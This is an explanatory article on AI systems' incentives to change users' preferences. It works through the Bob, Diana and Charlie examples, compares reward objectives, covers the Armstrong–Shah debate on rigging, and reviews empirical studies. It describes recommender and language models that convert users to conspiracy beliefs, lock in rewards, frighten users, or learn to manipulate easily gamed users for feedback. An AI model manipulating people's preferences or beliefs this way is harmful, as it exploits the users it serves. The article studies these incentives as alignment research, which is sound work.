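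In the original assistance game, $T$ changed only the state of the world. Here the robot's action can also change θ. We can use each reward function to evaluate any step, including steps taken when the person had a different one. For example, a sober person can say what her friends should do when she is drunk, and she may say something else once she is drunk.

Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would report if run on her now. That makes θ very broad, since such methods also pick up moods, hunger and mistaken beliefs. By this definition, a woman's θ changes when she tastes coffee and discovers she loves it, although in the bandit models her reward would stay the same and only her beliefs would change. Carroll and colleagues accept that counting a change of belief as a change of reward is debatable, but doubt any method can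 fully separate the two.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of $R_\theta$ over the horizon $H$, the number of steps the robot plans for. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have:

$$\nexists\, \pi \ \text{ such that } \ \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big] \ \text{ for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

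If all her possible selves agree on what the robot should do, it doesn't matter that she changes. The trouble starts when they disagree.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob has no time for conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing turns him back. His two reward functions score the actions like this:

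| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced Bob | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a believer, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing. No policy satisfies both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

One apparently fair answer is to let Bob judge each step as he is at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

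$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } 0) + R_{\theta_1}(\text{step } 1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(\text{step } H-1)$$

The first conspiracy theory loses 100, because natural Bob is still there to judge it. Each later one gains 100. Showing them at every step therefore earns $-100 + 100(H-1)$, while doing nothing earns $10H$. Over two steps that is 0 against 20, and the system should leave Bob alone. Over three steps it is 100 against 30, and the system should convert him. The table gives the totals for ten steps:

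| Who judges | Always show them | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, throughout | −1,000 | 100 |
| Influenced Bob, throughout | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| Whichever Bob is there at the time | 800 | 100 |

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off converted. Carroll and colleagues answer that this requires adding up rewards over time and comparing natural Bob's 100 with influenced Bob's 100. Cyert and DeGroot's consumer had the same difficulty comparing a coffee lover's enjoyment with a tea lover's. Bob also can't protect himself by stating his objection more strongly. If natural Bob rated the material at −1,000, converting him would still yield more total reward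 from the thirteenth step on. If influenced Bob then raised his own rating to 1,000, that point would move back to the third step.

### Serving the person she was at the start

Another answer is to fix the judge at the beginning:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } 0) + R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } 1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } H-1)$$

This objective is called initial reward. A designer who learns someone's reward function once and then trains a robot on it comes close to using this objective. The robot seems to have nothing to gain from changing the person, since her later opinions don't count. If Bob starts out natural, the robot leaves him alone.

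But if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps feeding him conspiracy material. If he happens to lose interest, it will draw him back in over his objections. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward every month may not help, because once locked in, Bob will ask for more of the same. They also imagine a therapy chatbot whose user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the designer learns the user's reward. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

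A robot that serves a person's initial reward can even push them away from that reward. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. A robot that serves this ambition urges him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates his life at −10 per step, but the robot keeps urging him to write because it still serves his original ambition.

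A cooking game shows how both objectives can lead a robot to influence a person's preferences without persuasion. A woman earns 25 points for each finished dish, which takes three onions and one plate. She also gets θ points of enjoyment for each onion she adds and 1 − θ for each plate she delivers. A dish is therefore worth 26 to her if she enjoys only plates and 28 if she enjoys only onions. Each time she handles an onion, θ moves halfway towards 1, so she comes to enjoy adding onions more. If she starts out enjoying only plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until she takes up onions and comes to enjoy them. A robot that maximises initial reward instead has a reason to keep her from ever touching an onion, even when adding one would raise the score.

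### Putting her state into the reward

Formally, one can always remove the problem by treating θ as part of the state of the world, just as one can include the weather for a woman who wants tea on cold days and coffee on warm ones. For any rule $U$ that scores a complete history of states, reward parameters and actions, we can define a new state that contains everything that has happened so far, and a reward that is zero until the last step, when it equals $U$. This gives an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function, and Carroll and colleagues prove that its best policies are exactly those that maximise $U$.

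But the designer has to choose $U$ first, and the construction works just as well for a rule that protects natural Bob as for one that serves influenced Bob. If the designer skips this choice and writes the reward as $R(s, \theta, a)$, the obvious reading is that each step is evaluated using the θ at that step. This is real-time reward, and a robot that maximizes it will convert Bob.

The mathematical structure of the problem doesn't settle the choice either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic and glad of nudges, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10, but when energetic, she rates them at 100 and −100. Bob's case has the same numbers and the same mathematical form. Many people who would protect natural Bob would also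 want the trainer to nudge Diana, but a formula that uses only the states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike. A richer description could distinguish them if the designers knew what to include.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose reward should count. Several refer to inaction, a policy under which the robot does nothing and the person changes as she would have without the robot.

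| Objective | Whose reward counts | Influence it invites | Where it is too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hers at each step | Making her easier to please | Seldom |
| Final | Hers at the end, applied to every step | Any change that makes her approve afterwards | Seldom |
| Initial | Hers at the start | Holding her in place, or pushing Derek into poetry | Blocks changes she would later welcome |
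| Natural shifts | Those she would have had under inaction | Whatever those selves would favour, including Derek's poetry | Gives up on helping her grow beyond what would have happened anyway |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, but her reward must evolve as it would under inaction | None | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
| Myopic | Hers now, for one step only | Clickbait, or feeding a Bob who already believes | Can't plan help that takes several steps |
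| Privileged | One that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick, and may still move her away from it | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All those she could have | Only changes that each of them prefers to inaction | Any single self can veto |

Final reward restricts the robot least. Even when the robot plans only one step ahead, it converts Bob, because the converted Bob judges that step afterwards and gives it 100, whereas an unconverted Bob would give inaction 10. The standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, since people compare responses after reading them. They may then prefer a response because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides its flaws.

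ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, and UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π qualifies if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the robot picks one that can't be made better for one self without becoming worse for another. This protects Bob but leaves Diana on the couch, because tired Diana's objection rules out the nudge. Carroll and colleagues regard this caution as the approach's main weakness.

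An example from Carroll and colleagues suggests a different weakness. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but aims for two, and he rates this at −1. A robot can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He always falls one unit short of his aim, so he now drinks two, but he rates this at −5 because missing the target worries him. Under ParetoUD, the robot should frighten him, because he prefers drinking two units to one whichever target he judges by. The anxiety doesn't count against this, because it comes from the change in his reward function, and each reward function scores only what happens in the world. Carroll and colleagues mark this outcome as hard to assess, and they say that letting people's reward functions also score changes to those functions would be a useful extension.

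### How far ahead the robot plans

The system left Bob alone when it planned two steps ahead but converted him when it planned three. More generally, Carroll and colleagues prove that permanently changing someone's reward is optimal for any sufficiently long horizon if her average real-time reward afterwards would be higher than the best average without the change. In Bob's case, the average is 100 with the change and 10 without it. A longer horizon also makes new kinds of influence possible, because a robot that plans ten steps ahead can't learn to carry out a campaign of persuasion that takes twenty.

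Shortening the horizon isn't a safe remedy, though. Clickbait raises a reader's interest at once but makes her distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead accounts for the lost trust and offers proper news, except at the last step, when no later recommendations remain. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. The best horizon therefore depends on whether the harm arrives before or after the reward, and a single system may face both kinds of harm.

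Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's reward evolve differently than it would if the robot did nothing. This definition covers changes that are side effects as well as changes the robot gains from. A robot that worked Derek into misery would count even if its designers had trained it to ignore his later feelings.

### Can an assistance game be rigged?

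In an assistance game, the robot's uncertainty about θ may remove its incentive to tamper with the reward, because a robot trying to learn the correct θ gains nothing by forcing a wrong value. Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah debated this in 2020.

Suppose a robot gives even odds that a woman prefers tea or coffee. Serving her favourite is worth 1 if it is tea and 0.8 if it is coffee, which takes longer, and serving the other drink is worth nothing. If the robot asks, she answers correctly nine times in ten, so asking and obeying is worth

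$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.81$$

The robot could also bribe her to say "tea". If its designers have fixed the rule that saying "tea" means a 90% chance that she wants tea, the robot expects a reward of 0.9 from the bribe and will offer it. Armstrong calls this rigging. In his example, a robot waits for a human to choose between cake and death, finds death easier to supply, and tries to make her say "death".

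Shah replied that a robot playing an assistance game optimally can't do this. It uses Bayes' rule, so the average of its possible later beliefs must equal its present belief. An honest answer will move its belief to 90% half the time and to 10% the other half, which averages to the present 50%. A bribed answer carries no information, so the belief stays at 50%. The robot therefore values the bribe at 0.5 and asks honestly. Rigging is possible only if the part of the robot that chooses actions uses information that the part that updates beliefs lacks.

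Armstrong objected, in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* (2020), that the same behaviour can return without any mismatch. Suppose a person would refuse heroin if asked, but would ask for more after someone had forced it on her. A robot that assumes she knows her reward must find a reward function under which both answers are right. One candidate is that she wants no heroin unless she has already had some, and then wants it very much. If heroin is worth enough to her in the second case, forcing it on her is the best policy, and the robot has tricked neither her nor itself. The robot only needs to know how she would answer in each case, so it can reach this conclusion without seeing either happen.

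Armstrong argued that excluding rewards with two parts wouldn't help, since hunger has the same form: people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. Some changes in preference are also welcome. A woman who feels sick at the thought of strawberries might come to love them after a few tries, and most people would let a robot persuade her to try one. The robot needs some assumption that distinguishes persuading her to try a strawberry from forcing heroin on her, and the rules of probability don't provide one.

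Shah then explained that he had claimed only that, given a prior over rewards, an optimal robot does not rig the learning process relative to that prior. He agreed that a bad prior or a bad rule for interpreting people leads to bad behaviour, and that assuming people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". He also said that assistance games don't come close to addressing the case in which people learn new preferences. Armstrong accepted that he had misread Shah, but added that a robot can rig some rules that look like honest learning. For example, it can completely rig the rule "start at even odds and update on whatever the programmer says".

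Shah's result holds for the game as defined because the robot cannot change θ. The bribe shows why the result matters. In Bob's case, the robot can be certain of θ at every moment and still gain by changing it, so it can influence θ even though it has nothing to rig.

### Measured shifts in what people choose

Whether current AI systems change what people want is separate from whether they have an incentive to do so. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, studied how people choose between confiding in a human and confiding in an AI. Beforehand, people expected humans to give more emotional support than AIs (by 0.43 standard deviations) but also to be more judgmental (by 0.71).

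In two experiments, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they wanted to talk to an AI or a human. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and had them chat by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The analysis covers 529 people who talked to an AI and 415 who talked to a human. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted an AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one in the future, whether or not they had wanted one at first.

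Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people had daily five-minute conversations with an AI. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI as partners for personal matters, but only when the conversations were personal. Familiarity with the chatbot alone probably doesn't explain the shift, since impersonal conversations would have built familiarity too.

This is good evidence that contact with an AI changes later choices, because the random assignment rules out the possibility that people already inclined towards AI sought it out. It is weaker evidence of a changed reward, because people who expected little support from a chatbot may have found out that it was better than they thought. Shi and colleagues suggest that exposure updates people's beliefs about what AI can offer. The movement away from humans is harder to explain this way, since talking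 to a chatbot taught people nothing new about their friends, unless the comparison made their friends look worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which followed people over several weeks, each with an assigned chatbot, points to that possibility in its title.

Experiments on persuasion give larger numbers, though for opinions rather than preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given basic demographic facts about the people it debated, was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Most people would call this change an improvement, though it is the reverse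 of the one in Bob's example.

None of these experiments shows that training rewarded the system for the change it produced. The evidence for that comes from simulations. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models could learn to manipulate the few users whose feedback was easy to game. This may happen even when such users are a very small share of the total. A developer who checked only average behaviour might miss the manipulation, because the model can behave well with other users.

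### Standards for acceptable change

If no formula over rewards can distinguish Bob from Diana, the standard has to come from elsewhere, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it come from the system's role. They argue that preferences change too much and depend too heavily on context to be a broad assistant's target. Instead, they propose that a narrow system should meet the criteria for its task, a general one should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate these standards.

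This approach handles the cases of Bob and Diana well. A personal trainer's job includes nudging reluctant people, but a news service's job does not include turning its readers into conspiracy theorists, so the same numbers can lead to different actions. The approach also matches how we judge people, since we expect a doctor and a bartender to respond differently to the same request.

It works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which may be Diana's trainer at seven and her news service at eight. A good assistant shouldn't manipulate her, but people disagree about where encouragement ends and manipulation begins. Assistants can also change the standards that are supposed to regulate their influence. If talking to chatbots makes people readier to confide in them, people may come to expect a good assistant to be a confidant, and in a later negotiation they would approve what they might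 have refused in an earlier one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have moved the question of whose judgement counts from one person's selves to a group of people over time. That is progress because groups can argue and vote, but their preferences can change too.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the mathematics and add limits on how a system may change someone. They regard ParetoUD as too cautious and influence as unavoidable. In their proposal, the system improves its best estimate of her well-being subject to five constraints:

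- **Inner coherence:** it should not set her short-term wants against her goals, identity and values.
- **Reflective endorsement:** at the end, she should not wish that things had gone differently.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
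- **Empowerment:** the less sure it is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Epistemic integrity handles more of these examples than the others do. It forbids converting Bob if the theories are false and exaggerating the dangers of dehydration to Charlie, but allows the trainer to nudge Diana. It doesn't rule out getting someone addicted to heroin, since a person can become addicted without believing anything false.

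The reflective endorsement constraint fails in Bob's case. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the person's preferences at the final moment, as final reward does, and after being influenced, Bob endorses everything that happened to him. The constraint would catch a system whose influence people regretted, unless the system also removed the regret.

For bounded influence, they compare the person's expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under the baseline $\pi_0$, and limit both the gap at each step and the total:

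$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

Because the formula compares averages, it can miss large changes. If θ is a position on a political scale, a system that tossed a coin and pushed her far to the left or equally far to the right would leave the average unchanged, so the measured influence would be zero. Comparing the whole spread of possible outcomes would fix this.

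Choosing the baseline is a deeper problem. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in others, and they admit that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide if a person is already heading for addiction or violence. Experiments can sometimes measure such a baseline. In one they cite, people who lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. This shows how much the platform had changed them, but not how much change is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave $B$, $\delta_{\max}$ and the other tolerances open and say that setting them requires moral choices. Their constraints are therefore closer to a list of things to measure than to a standard anyone could apply today.

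Tomašev and colleagues worry more about change that an assistant prevents. In their model, a user has values $V$, her assistant has a model $M$ of those values, and $E$ stands for the values that would suit her present circumstances:

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

The assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength α, experience pulls her towards $E$ with strength $w$, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. If $E$ drifts steadily, she ends up following it at a delay of

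$$\frac{1}{w}\Big(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big)$$

steps. With their default of $w = 0.05$, she is 20 steps behind without an assistant. With α and λ both at their default of 0.1 she is 40 behind, and raising α to 0.5 makes it 120. Meanwhile, the assistant stays 10 steps behind *her*, whatever α is. To her it looks as well matched as ever, so she has no reason to trust it less while they both fall behind. If society's norms also follow what people currently value, the drag slows the norms as well.

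They prove that any constant pull makes the outcome worse in this model, and that a stronger pull makes it worse still. The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the assistant pulls her towards her past, but it is still useful because it shows that the ratio of α to λ is what matters. An assistant that updated ten times as fast, with α at 0.1, would leave her only 22 steps behind. But because it would follow her latest preferences so closely, it would also follow any change it had just caused.

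Tomašev and colleagues propose weakening the pull whenever her values are far from $E$ and letting it recover once she has caught up. In simulations, this frees users who would be trapped by a constant pull. But a real assistant would have to know $E$, and if designers knew which values suited her circumstances, most of the problem would already be solved. They acknowledge that their model treats every drift in $E$ as an improvement, even though some drifts, such as the erosion of human rights, are harmful and a firm anchor would protect people from them.

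They also draw on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues that a person whose values change should act on a weighted average of her past, present and future selves. Each conspiracy theory is 110 worse than inaction for natural Bob and 200 better for influenced Bob, so the average protects him only if natural Bob gets more than 200/310 of the weight, or about 65%. Diana's numbers are the same, so giving tired Diana enough weight to protect Bob in his case would deny her the nudge. To protect Bob and still nudge Diana, somebody would have to decide that energetic Diana deserves more weight than influenced Bob.
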